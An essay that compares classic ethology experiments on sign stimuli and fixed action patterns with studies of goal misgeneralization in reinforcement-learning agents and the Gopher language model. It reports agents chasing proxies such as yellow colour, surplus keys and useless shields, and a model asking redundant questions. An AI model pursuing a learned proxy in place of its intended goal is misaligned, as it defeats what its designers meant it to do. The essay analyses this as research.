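In spring the male three-spined stickleback turns red on the throat and belly, takes over a territory, builds a nest and fights off other males. Tinbergen and his students prepared two series of models, each containing dead sticklebacks as well as cruder imitations. One series was red underneath, and the other had the silver and greenish-black colouring of a female or a non-breeding male. They put the models into more than 20 occupied territories, one at a time and in irregular order. The resident males attacked the red models much more intensely, although some were only roughly fish-shaped. Even the most realistic models without red had little or no effect.

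In a second experiment they removed the owner and left a model in its place. A neighbouring male normally tries to move into an empty territory at once. A red model delayed him noticeably, but a neutral one hardly did.

Other features controlled other responses. A male would fight a model that pointed head down, which is how a stickleback threatens a rival. If the experimenters tilted the same model head up, like a female ready to spawn, he would lead it to his nest. Males always courted a very crude dummy with a swollen abdomen but responded little to a real dead stickleback with a normal abdomen. A male that had grown up without ever seeing another stickleback responded to the same features.

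The ornithologist David Lack found something similar in English robins. A robin with a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was spotted brown.

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. Friedrich Goethe presented four newly hatched chicks with two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. The two chicks taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head, and the two from an incubator also preferred the red. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles. Tinbergen thought these tests proved the effect of the patch beyond doubt, but he wanted to know what other colours would do and whether it mattered where on the bill the patch was. He investigated these questions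 using models of the bill, in a study he published with A. C. Perdeck in 1950.

### Repeating the classic experiments

When Tinbergen moved to Oxford, he left some of his models and original gull data in Leiden. Machteld (2013), a former student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate examined this material and found that Tinbergen's published accounts had drifted further and further from the data. In the original counts, the chicks had pecked more at a bill with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures. He eventually described the experiment as if he had shown every model equally often, which he had never done.

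ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the models. When the red-patched model appeared more often than the others, it again failed to come first, because the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately. When all the models appeared equally often, the chicks preferred red, and the ranking of the other models stayed the same. So Tinbergen's conclusion about red was probably right, although he had reached it by correcting his data rather than by doing the experiment.

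The number of pecks therefore depends on how often a chick has seen a model as well as on what the model looks like. Artificial agents are easier to test in this respect, because an experimenter can show a target to a feedforward network with fixed weights thousands of times without changing how the network responds to it.

The stickleback result has held up less well. In *Waning of the aggressive response to male models in the three-spined stickleback*, Herz, Peeke and Wyers (1969) showed territorial males crude wooden models for two minutes a day over 12 days. The models differed only in how much red they had, and this made no significant difference to the males' aggression, which fell to a low level by the end. In *The Effects of Male Nuptial Coloration On Stickleback Aggression*, males even tended to bite a dummy without red more than one with it, although individuals varied considerably.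 The paper suggests that red can intimidate a rival as well as provoke him. This fits Tinbergen's second experiment, in which a red model kept neighbours out. If red does both, a low number of bites doesn't show that a male is ignoring it, because the two effects may be cancelling out.

Baerends (1976), in *The Significance of Colour Patterns in Fish*, admits that the early experimenters moved their models by hand, with only rough standardization, and did not quantify their results by later standards. With better methods, the effect still appears in some populations. Bolnick (2016) describes an experiment with 3D-printed models in two lakes of sticklebacks. Residents of the lake with red males attacked red-throated models more, and residents of the lake with dark males attacked dark models more. Aggression towards the two colours also varied with depth, which suggests that the light mattered.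 Red may well be a sign stimulus for some sticklebacks but not for the whole species.

Gull chicks raise a different difficulty, because their preference for a feature may have nothing to do with the supposed target. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson (1970) put chicks in an arena with two illuminated panels and waited for them to approach one. Although there was no bill to peck at, the chicks in the first experiment chose red over green in 69% to 81% of trials, depending on how bright the red was. They propose that a filter between the eye and the response passes on signals from red-sensitive cells more strongly than those from green-sensitive cells. If they are right, the chick's preference for a red patch may come partly from a general bias in how it sees and only partly from anything specific to being fed.

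### Exaggerated targets and the adding of features

If a feature controls a response, exaggerating the feature may strengthen the response. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that an animal responds to more strongly than to the natural one. In the 1950s and 1960s, Baerends made about 200 false eggs and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Gulls, like geese, roll a stray egg back into the nest. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls paid little attention to an egg's colour or spots and would not retrieve a flat one. Square eggs were unpopular too, but a gull would do everything it could to retrieve a big one with rounded corners. Tinbergen similarly found that chicks pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model of the parent's head.

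An animal that compared each object with a stored picture of its egg should prefer the closest match. A gull's preference for an egg that is too big suggests that it responds to size itself, within the range of shapes it accepts. The gull could still have a goal, because one that wanted the healthiest possible chick might also prefer large eggs, but it would have to believe wrongly that gulls can lay eggs that big.

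Alfred Seitz, who studied cichlid fish, gave a more general account of how features combine. He found that the male of one species would fight rather crude dummies as long as they had broad flat sides, a glossy silver or blue surface, and bright spots. His rule of heterogeneous summation, as Baerends explains it, states that the effect of a dummy depends less on its overall likeness to the natural object than on the summed value of the features it has. One can write this as

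v(x) = Σ_i w_i φ_i(x)

where φ_i(x) is 1 if dummy x has feature i and 0 if it does not, and w_i is how much that feature contributes to a given response. Two dummies with no feature in common can then be equally effective. The weights belong to a response and not to the object, so the same feature may count for a great deal in fighting and for nothing in courtship. Baerends adds that a feature's size, its intensity and its place on the model can also matter, so a list of features that are simply present or absent is only an approximation.

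Cichlids also show that experience can change how much weight each cue carries. A male that Seitz reared in isolation fought the same dummies as other males, but it courted things as simple as a silvery ball. Males with normal experience never courted a dummy, however accurate it was. Baerends describes a species whose young follow their parents, which are grey and red. Young fish raised without parents followed dummies of nearly any colour throughout the four weeks of testing. Those raised with parents gradually lost interest in other colours, until only dummies that combined red with silver still attracted them strongly.

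How easily a cue can be replaced depends on the species. The young of one cichlid species normally prefer blue, green and dark models, but an experimenter got them to prefer red by replacing their parents with a moving red model on the first day they swam freely. Young jewel fish, which start with a preference for red, were much more resistant to such training. These learned and partly learned cues are a better precedent for artificial agents than the innate ones, because an agent acquires all its cues in training but learns some features more easily than others.

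### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues did something close to a dummy experiment on an agent in a maze. During training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random each time. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). It seemed to have learned to look for something yellow rather than a line.

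In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that the two objects had not been equally visible. The program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, and this made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. If the agent always went to the gem when the line had disappeared, it would have to choose the gem in only 78% of the other mazes to reach 89% overall.

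To remove this difference, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and, when yellow, were exactly the same shade. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of runs counts as a full preference. Most of the agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference.

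But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents preferred the line to the gem. A preference for yellow over shape does not predict this.

Their explanation depends on how the agent receives colour. Its input consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. During training, an agent can therefore find the yellow line through either channel. If it relies on the green channel and the background is black, a green line looks to that agent exactly like the line it was trained on, while a red line is invisible. Such an agent should prefer a green line to a yellow gem and a yellow gem to a red line. An agent that relies on the red channel should have the reverse order of preference. Either channel leads to the reward, so chance events in training can decide which one an agent uses.

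To test this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. As the explanation predicts, the more an agent preferred the green line to the red one, the more it tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

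The colour channel does not explain all of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape. When the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its skill in the maze. An experimenter who had trained only that agent could have concluded that colour influences such agents much more than shape does.

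As with the gull chicks, what looked like a preference about the target partly reflected how visual signals reach the response. An observer who saw only the first test would probably have described the agent's goal as reaching yellow things. For an agent that relied on the green channel, "reaching things bright in the green channel" would have predicted its later choices much better, but no human observer would have thought of that description without varying the colours.

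### Preferences between coloured shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger experiment of this kind. Their agents moved around 8 × 8 mazes in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a target object and lost 0.1 for every other move, and a run ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached a target. The 12 target objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in black, red or blue.

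Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. Their main analysis of the agents' preferences used these 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the modelling, they trained another 190 agents with a second, worthless object in the maze during at least part of the training, for a total of 298.

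In the tests, each agent faced two objects at once. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

Since no agent had ever had to choose between two rewarded objects, its choices in these tests might have been haphazard. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent prefers object A to object B with probability

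P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. This is the principle behind Elo ratings in chess. It reduces 276 choice frequencies to 24 scores, and it rules out systematic circles, such as a preference for crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Averaged over all the agents and leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of cases.

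The scores also show that the agents generally responded more to shape than to colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with their line and gem. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mainly went for red things. Agents typically did not pursue most of the objects, although those trained on a greater number of distinct features pursued more of them.

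Early training had lasting effects. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, even though neither earned it anything in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to respond more strongly to that feature in the second stage and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross learned to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. As a result, reversing the order of two such targets could substantially change an agent's preferences.

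### How the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these results with a model called latent policy gradients. Each agent's preferences depend on ten numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value of an object with features φ is

v = φ · S w

where S is a table, the same for every agent, that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. An agent alone with the object reaches it with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v). The model simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to increase P + τh(P). The term h(P) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when P is one half, and τ determines how much it counts. Without this term the value would grow forever. With it, the direction and size of each step are

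(1 − τv) P (1 − P) Sᵀφ

so w changes only along the features of the current target, and learning stops when the target's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and a success rate of about 81%. The second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced.

A simplified example shows how this produces persistence and interference. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, all values start at 0, and learning stops when the target's value reaches 1. The agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross.

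| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Red and the cross share the remaining 0.5 equally as the agent learns, so the cross ends with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage involves them. The agent should even prefer a red diamond, worth 1.25, to the red cross it has just trained on, worth 1. In the real data, features gain value at very different rates. In the fitted model, the cross has a learning rate more than five times that of black, so the outcome depends on which features are involved.

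The model closely resembles the theory of conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In their theory, when an animal meets several cues together and an outcome follows, the strength V_i of each cue changes by

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

where α_i is how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV adds up the strengths of all the cues present. An animal that has already learned that a tone predicts food therefore learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, an effect known as blocking. Brown and Young's factor (1 − τv) does the same work as (λ − ΣV), with 1/τ in place of λ. In both cases the features present share whatever remains to be learned, so a feature that already has a high value leaves less for the others.

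Brown and Young measured how far each model's predicted choice frequencies were from the observed ones. They compared the full model, which has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents together, with simpler versions and with scores fitted directly to each agent's choices.

| Description of the agents' choices | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.3679 |
| Model that ignores all but the last stage of training | 0.2041 |
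| Model in which no feature affects another | 0.1765 |
| Model that ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 |
| Full model | 0.1513 |
| Best sum of feature values, fitted to each agent | 0.1247 |
| Best separate score for each object, fitted to each agent | 0.0921 |

Ignoring the first stage of training makes the predictions much worse, so early training clearly matters, but ignoring the order makes them only slightly worse. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for little of the overall variation, and that their model may not capture this effect properly. After they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two stages, with an error of 0.1851, compared with 0.3776 for treating every outcome as equally likely.

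This success comes from agents that all used the same type of network and training algorithm, with only one random seed for each training sequence. The seed greatly affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, so some of the individual preferences here might change if someone repeated the training. The averages over many agents should be more stable.

### Why coherent preferences do not show a represented goal

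Consistent preferences seem to be a sign that an agent has goals. Economists similarly describe a rational person as someone whose choices fit a single scale of value. Brown and Young describe their agents as having values, and show that these values are stable enough to predict choices between objects the agents have never seen.

But Seitz's rule predicts the same consistency. If each feature adds a fixed amount to an object's pull, an agent that tends towards the object with the larger total will not have circular preferences. The agent does not have to represent the outcome of reaching an object. A stickleback whose tendency to attack was the sum of the effects of redness, posture and movement would also rank dummies consistently, even if it had no idea what attacking achieves.

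We can use the error table to estimate how much of the agents' coherence is explained by adding colour and shape values. Giving each object its own score reduces the error from 0.3679 to 0.0921 at best, a drop of 0.2758. Scoring each object as the sum of its colour and shape values reduces it to 0.1247 at best, a drop of 0.2432. The sums therefore achieve about 88% of the improvement that any scoring of the objects could achieve, with 10 numbers per agent instead of 24.

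Some of the other 12% probably comes from combinations of features that count for more or less than the sum of their parts. Brown and Young tried a model with an extra value for each pair of features. Its error was 0.1605, worse than the full model's, but it also left out the effects of one feature on another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the pairs. Even if the right combinations explained the rest, they would only be more complicated cues, like the one learned by the young cichlids that followed red together with silver.

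Rescorla and Wagner developed their model to explain Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. Their equation contains cues and strengths but no actions, so it cannot represent the knowledge that doing something brings about an outcome. Brown and Young's version concerns choices, but its variables are still values of colours and shapes. If such a model predicts an agent's preferences well, those preferences can't show that the agent represents reaching the object as an outcome.

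These results are also compatible with a represented goal. Someone choosing a flat may add up scores for its size, light and distance from work, and still plan carefully how to get it. An agent might likewise give each object a total score, represent the best one as its destination and find a route there. Brown and Young fitted the ten numbers to behaviour and did not look for them among the network's 4.8 million parameters, so their results don't show whether the agent pursues a represented goal or only responds to cues.

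The agents did more than rank objects. They also found their way past walls to reach them, which a triggered response could hardly do in a new maze. But a guided response might be enough, because the agents saw the whole maze, including both objects, at every step. Changing the object's colour or shape doesn't rule this out, because the object remains in view.

These tests therefore show only what an agent counts as its target. Designers can use the results to predict which objects will attract an agent in a new setting and to choose which features to vary in training. The results can also correct a mistaken description of the agent's goal, as they did for the agents that seemed to prefer yellow.

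Changing an object's appearance could be more informative if the agent had several different things to do with the object. The sticklebacks used redness to decide whom to fight and a swollen abdomen to decide whom to court, which suggests separate mechanisms for separate responses. If an agent had to fetch an object, avoid bumping into it and later return it, an experimenter could test whether the same features control all three behaviours. If they did, the agent might have a single representation of the object that all three behaviours use. However, a shared bias in vision could produce the same result, as the gull chicks' preference for red in two different situations suggests. Even a single representation of the object would not have to be a representation of a goal. The maze agents only had to reach an object, so their results give no evidence about whether different behaviours share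 a representation.

None of these maze studies tested an exaggerated version of a target, comparable to Baerends's giant eggs, either. Brown and Young drew all their objects to fit cells of the same size. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used colours at full strength, so no line could be yellower than the one in training. An experimenter could instead train agents on a small, dim line and then offer them a choice between that line and a larger, brighter one. If an agent's response grows with size and brightness, it should prefer the exaggerated line, even though it was never rewarded for reaching one. If the agent has learned to match a particular size and brightness, it should prefer the familiar line. As with the gulls, a preference for the exaggerated line would be compatible with a represented goal, since the agent might have learned to represent its target as something bright, with no upper limit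 on brightness.

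## Removing the point of an act while it is under way

The maze agents could see their target until they reached it, so their choices showed what attracted them but not what sustained their movement toward it. An experimenter can learn more by removing the target partway through the act, or by leaving it in place and removing whatever made it worth reaching. If the act continues anyway, its outcome was probably not controlling it. Ethologists drew this conclusion from two famous experiments, one on a goose and one on a wasp, but later work weakened it in both cases.

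### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, places her bill on the far side of the egg and draws the egg back under her breast. The egg tends to roll off to one side because of its shape, so she swings her bill left and right to keep it on course. In *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose*, Lorenz and Tinbergen (1938) describe taking the egg away after the goose had begun to pull. She kept drawing her bill back to the nest but stopped making the sideways corrections.

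A single act therefore had two parts under different control. The pull towards the nest behaved like a triggered response, in that the egg set it off and it then continued to its end without the egg. The sideways movements were a guided response, which ethologists call a "taxis", and depended from moment to moment on where the egg was rolling. Pellis, Gray and Cade (2009), in *The Judder of the Cricket*, describe this as one motor mechanism that needs no sensory feedback and another that does. Nobody could have separated the two parts by watching ordinary retrievals, in which both help to bring the egg home.

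Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz* quotes a textbook account in which an egg slips away from the goose. She returns to the nest, sees the egg still lying outside, and repeats the whole movement. A triggered response could produce the same repeated attempts as the pursuit of an outcome, because the sight of an egg outside the nest is the cue that starts the act, and that cue remains for as long as the egg is there.

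The ethologist George Barlow, in *How Animals Communicate* (1977), points out that people had confused the claim that such a movement needs no further input once it has begun with the claim that it ignores any further input. Taking the egg away tests only whether the goose needs it to finish the movement. A goose that can finish without the egg might still stop if a fox appeared.

Testing whether an animal ignores new input requires adding something that ought to change its movement. The few attempts that Barlow reviews had mixed results. Chicks hardly altered their drinking movement when experimenters disturbed them, but they kept their bills down longer in unusually shallow water. In a pilot experiment on tame lizards, Stamps held a male on each hand and brought one close to the other just as the other began the most stereotyped part of its display. The displaying lizard usually finished,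 but it often broke off. Barlow also found few clear cases of a movement running on. Apart from the goose, he names only the courtship of a butterfly and of a newt.

Even the goose's behaviour has another possible explanation. In Richard Marken's online demonstration *Fixed Action Pattern* (2014), the user moves a mouse to keep a cursor on a target until the program suddenly disconnects the mouse. The user keeps making the same movements for a while. So does a simulated control system, which acts to reduce the difference between what it senses and a set value. Marken proposes that the goose similarly controls the pressure of the egg against the back of her bill.

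If he is right, the pressure drops to zero when the egg disappears, and the goose pulls back further to restore it. The sideways movements stop because there is no deviation left to correct. A guided response could therefore explain both results. Film could still distinguish the two explanations, because a triggered pull should continue at its usual speed, whereas a goose trying to restore the pressure should probably speed up.

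The person holding the mouse certainly has a goal, but keeps moving after the change because it takes time to notice. Schleidt, whom Barlow cites, estimated that most movements of this kind last between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, typically about one second. An animal may well finish such a movement before it can notice that the point has gone, or because finishing is easier than stopping against its own momentum. Continuing the movement is evidence against a represented goal only if the animal continues for longer than it needs to notice the change and react.

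### How fixed is a fixed action pattern?

The name "fixed action pattern" also exaggerates how uniform these movements are. Barlow proposed "modal action pattern" instead, for a recognizable movement that varies around a typical form. To compare movements of different lengths, he used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was roughly 15% to 35% for the duration of most patterns he surveyed, and rarely below 1.5%. The duck displays filmed in an early study varied about as much, relative to their length, as other biological traits. They had seemed fixed because they were so short that their length could hardly vary much in absolute terms.

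Most of these figures combine several animals, which makes each animal look more variable than it is. In one population of lizards, 98% of the variation was between individuals. Schleidt and Barlow's criticism is therefore stronger against the idea that a whole species shares one form than against the idea that one animal repeats itself closely.

Variation can even be a sign of control. Male crickets judder during fights, jerking their bodies rapidly back and forth. Pellis and colleagues filmed six crickets juddering on a level floor and six facing down a 30-degree slope. On the slope, the crickets spread their legs further apart, which kept their bodies parallel to the floor. The judder took about a tenth of a second on both surfaces, and its average speed and extent did not differ significantly. Pellis and colleagues conclude that the crickets adjust their legs to keep the judder constant.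 The change in posture was clear, but with so few crickets and such large differences between them, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in the judder.

A movement that always comes out the same may be rigid, or the animal may be constantly correcting it. This is also true of an artificial agent that reliably reaches the same place, so an experimenter has to disturb the behaviour to tell which.

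### The digger wasp

The best-known story about rigid animal behaviour concerns digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that one wasp had done this forty times. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made his account famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

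In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to an experiment published in 1879 by the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and he gave up before she did. The other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony some distance away, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in by its antennae after two or three rounds, and the others eventually did the same. The next day, at a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time he moved the cricket. Fabre, who rejected evolution and believed that instinct was fixed, treated the second colony as an exception.

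George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, repeated the test on a grasshopper-hunting wasp of another *Sphex* species. The wasp broke out of the routine after about four repetitions on each of the first two days and after seven on the last day. *The Science of Life*, a 1931 book for general readers by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, described Fabre's and the Peckhams' results in the same paragraph. Wooldridge listed the book among his references, but he reported only Fabre's result and did not name him.

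Later studies found both kinds of behaviour. Baerends got wasps of one caterpillar-hunting species to repeat the visit up to twenty times before they pulled the prey in. Walter Teschner confirmed this in 1959, but found that a closely related species stopped making the visit after three or four repetitions. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. For each of 31 wasps, she moved the prey to 15 positions in random order, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five stopped and dragged the prey in.

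These numbers show how little a single long run proves. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that every wasp has the same chance p of breaking out in each round. Of the 22 wasps that either broke out or completed the series, 12 completed it, so

(1 − p)^15 ≈ 12/22

which makes p about 4%. Such a wasp would have about a 20% chance of repeating the visit forty times, since 0.96^40 ≈ 0.20. Real wasps surely differ from each other, and Fabre's belonged to another species. But a run of forty does not require an animal that could never do anything else. How endless the repetition looks also depends on when the experimenter stops.

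Breaking out of the repetition doesn't prove that a wasp has a goal, either. If each visit makes the next one slightly less likely, much as the sticklebacks' aggression towards wooden models faded over 12 days, the wasp will eventually skip the visit and go on to the next step, pulling the prey in. The Peckhams' wasp repeated the visit more often on the last day than on the first, so she does not seem to have learned that it was unnecessary.

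The behavior of one of Teschner's wasps is harder to explain this way. Her nest was on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round at the entrance. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it to a spot above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned. A fading response could make her skip a step, but it would not give her a new way to hold the caterpillar.

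The repeated visit may also be more useful than it looks. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so going in puts them in position to pull the prey. To skip the visit, they would have to learn to turn somewhere else. Teschner noted that the older reports, including Fabre's, do not make clear whether their wasps turned inside the burrow. The visit might also help against parasites. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

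A use of this kind explains why evolution might favour the repetition, but it doesn't show whether the wasp represents that use. It does undermine the argument that an animal wasn't tracking the point of an act if it carried on after the act had lost that point. That argument fails if the experimenter was wrong about what the point was.

Rigidity in one step is also weak evidence of rigidity in the rest of an animal's behaviour. The wasps that Baerends caught in a loop of twenty visits look after several nests at once. A wasp inspects a nest without bringing a caterpillar, and what she finds affects how much food she brings later that day and even the next day. Baerends showed this by changing the contents of artificial plaster nests. The wasp must therefore keep some record of each nest's condition while she is away, even though an experimenter can make her repeat the same behaviour over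 and over at the entrance.

Keijzer suggests that the simpler story persists partly because the experimenter has complete control over the wasp. He cites a study in which moving images that normally looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. Someone watching a computer program being tricked could easily react the same way. Their feeling that the program has been exposed as a mere mechanism is not evidence about how it works.

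### Surplus keys

The closest tests on artificial systems date from 2022 and used small game-playing networks and a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. They are good evidence that a system can continue an act that no longer serves a purpose, but not of how often current systems do so.

In one of these tests, Langosco and colleagues put an agent in a maze with keys and chests. The agent collects keys by touching them and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key. Each chest it opens uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests.

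Once the agent holds as many keys as there are unopened chests, further keys are useless. Yet it went out of its way to collect all the remaining keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

Like the CoinRun agent, this one has no memory, so a triggered response would have to be a chain of short moves, each with its own cue. Such a chain would be unlikely to lead the agent through unfamiliar mazes to one key after another. An agent with a guided response would head for any visible key, useful or not, and so would an agent that represents a proxy goal of collecting as many keys as possible. Collecting surplus keys is therefore evidence against a triggered response, but it doesn't distinguish between a guided response and a proxy goal.

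The distraction by the inventory is more informative. An agent that wanted to have keys would gain nothing by chasing the ones it already had, but an agent that steered by the look of a key might well head for a picture of one. This favours a guided response, though not decisively. The agent may have had the goal of reaching keys and failed to recognize that the display was not part of the maze. It had probably seldom seen a full inventory, because in training it could use most keys soon after finding them. The agent kept trying for the rest of the episode, but this is not evidence against a goal, because a network without memory keeps no record of its failed attempts. Langosco and colleagues also do not say how often the inventory distracted the agent.

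As with the wasps' visits, it matters how much the agent lost through the behaviour. The training algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 50 steps before the last chest reduces the value of that chest by only about 5%. Even an agent that represented the intended goal of opening chests would therefore lose little by being careless about surplus keys, but it would lose much more by spending a whole episode on the inventory display.

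### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld is a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Every attack on an agent with a shield destroys both the monster and the shield. The shields lose their use during the episode, once the last monster is gone, and only apples matter from then on.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. They trained ten agents for each length, left out the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight 100 times. Only the agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting too many shields. Those trained on 100 or 200 steps behaved almost identically, and once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

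Even the short-episode agents collected fewer shields than one would expect if they were responding to shields alone or had an unconditional goal of collecting them. The simple version of each explanation therefore fails, but each is easy to modify to fit this result. Monsters might strengthen the agent's response to a shield, as one feature adds to the effect of another in Seitz's rule for fish. Or the agent might have a goal that gives shields more weight when monsters are around.

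The agents might even have had the intended goal, and only seemed to misgeneralize it because they held a false belief about monsters. An agent that wanted to avoid attacks, but had almost never seen a grid stay free of monsters, would have good reason to keep stocking up in case they came back. The act would then have a purpose that the observer had overlooked, as in Teschner's and Brockmann's explanations of the wasp's visits. Shah and colleagues' data don't distinguish between these possibilities.

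The game's rules allow a better test. The agent can carry at most ten shields and receives the current number as part of its input. When no monsters are left to use shields up, its inventory can fill. An agent that wanted shields for protection, or wanted to own as many as possible, should then turn to apples, provided it understands the limit, whereas one that steered towards shields would keep running over them. Starting the short-episode agents in a grid without monsters would also help. If they collect too many shields from the first step, the unfamiliar length of the episode cannot be the cause.

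### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found something similar without reinforcement learning in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt described a computer that evaluates simple expressions, asks for the value of any unknown variable, and gives the result once it knows all the values. This description was followed by ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

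Gopher correctly handled expressions with one and three unknowns, although it had seen only examples with two. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied that 6 was 6.

The simplest triggered response would be a fixed script that always asks two questions after a request, whatever the expression. The results for one and three unknowns rule this out. However, a short rule based on cues fits all the results. Under this rule, the model asks a question after a request. After a reply, it asks another if some letter still lacks a value, and otherwise it answers. The proxy goal that Shah and colleagues suggest, querying the user at least once before answering, fits equally well. A goal of obtaining a value for every term does not fit, because the model would then have asked about the 2 as well.

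The redundant question may also have had a use. Gopher was trained to continue text, and every example in the prompt began with the computer asking something. The written instructions implied that it should answer 6 + 2 at once, but the examples could suggest that an opening question was part of the format. A person who had to guess the rules from the same page might also have hesitated. The test is also closer to Fabre's, in which the wasp went into a burrow she had already visited, than to the goose experiment, in which the egg disappeared while the act was under way, because 6 + 2 contained no unknowns from the start.

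A small change to the dialogue would distinguish the cue rule from the proxy goal. The user could ask for 6 + 2 and then, before the model has said anything, add that 6 is 6. The model should then answer if a stated value is its cue for answering, but it should still ask something if its goal is to query the user at least once. The test would need several wordings, because the model might respond unusually to an unusual message.

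### Taking away the proxy itself

In all these experiments the proxy remained available. There were still keys after the agent had enough for every chest and shields after the monsters had gone, Gopher could always ask another question, and the guide that led another of Shah and colleagues' agents astray stayed with that agent. Making a proxy useless shows whether the system is pursuing the intended goal, but not whether the system represents the proxy as a goal or merely responds to it, because in both cases the system should carry on while the proxy is there.

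Lorenz and Tinbergen did the reverse, leaving the nest in place and removing the egg. The equivalent in Keys and Chests would be to delete a key when the agent is halfway down a corridor towards it. The closest existing experiment is probably the one in which the CoinRun agent ran on through a passable end wall.

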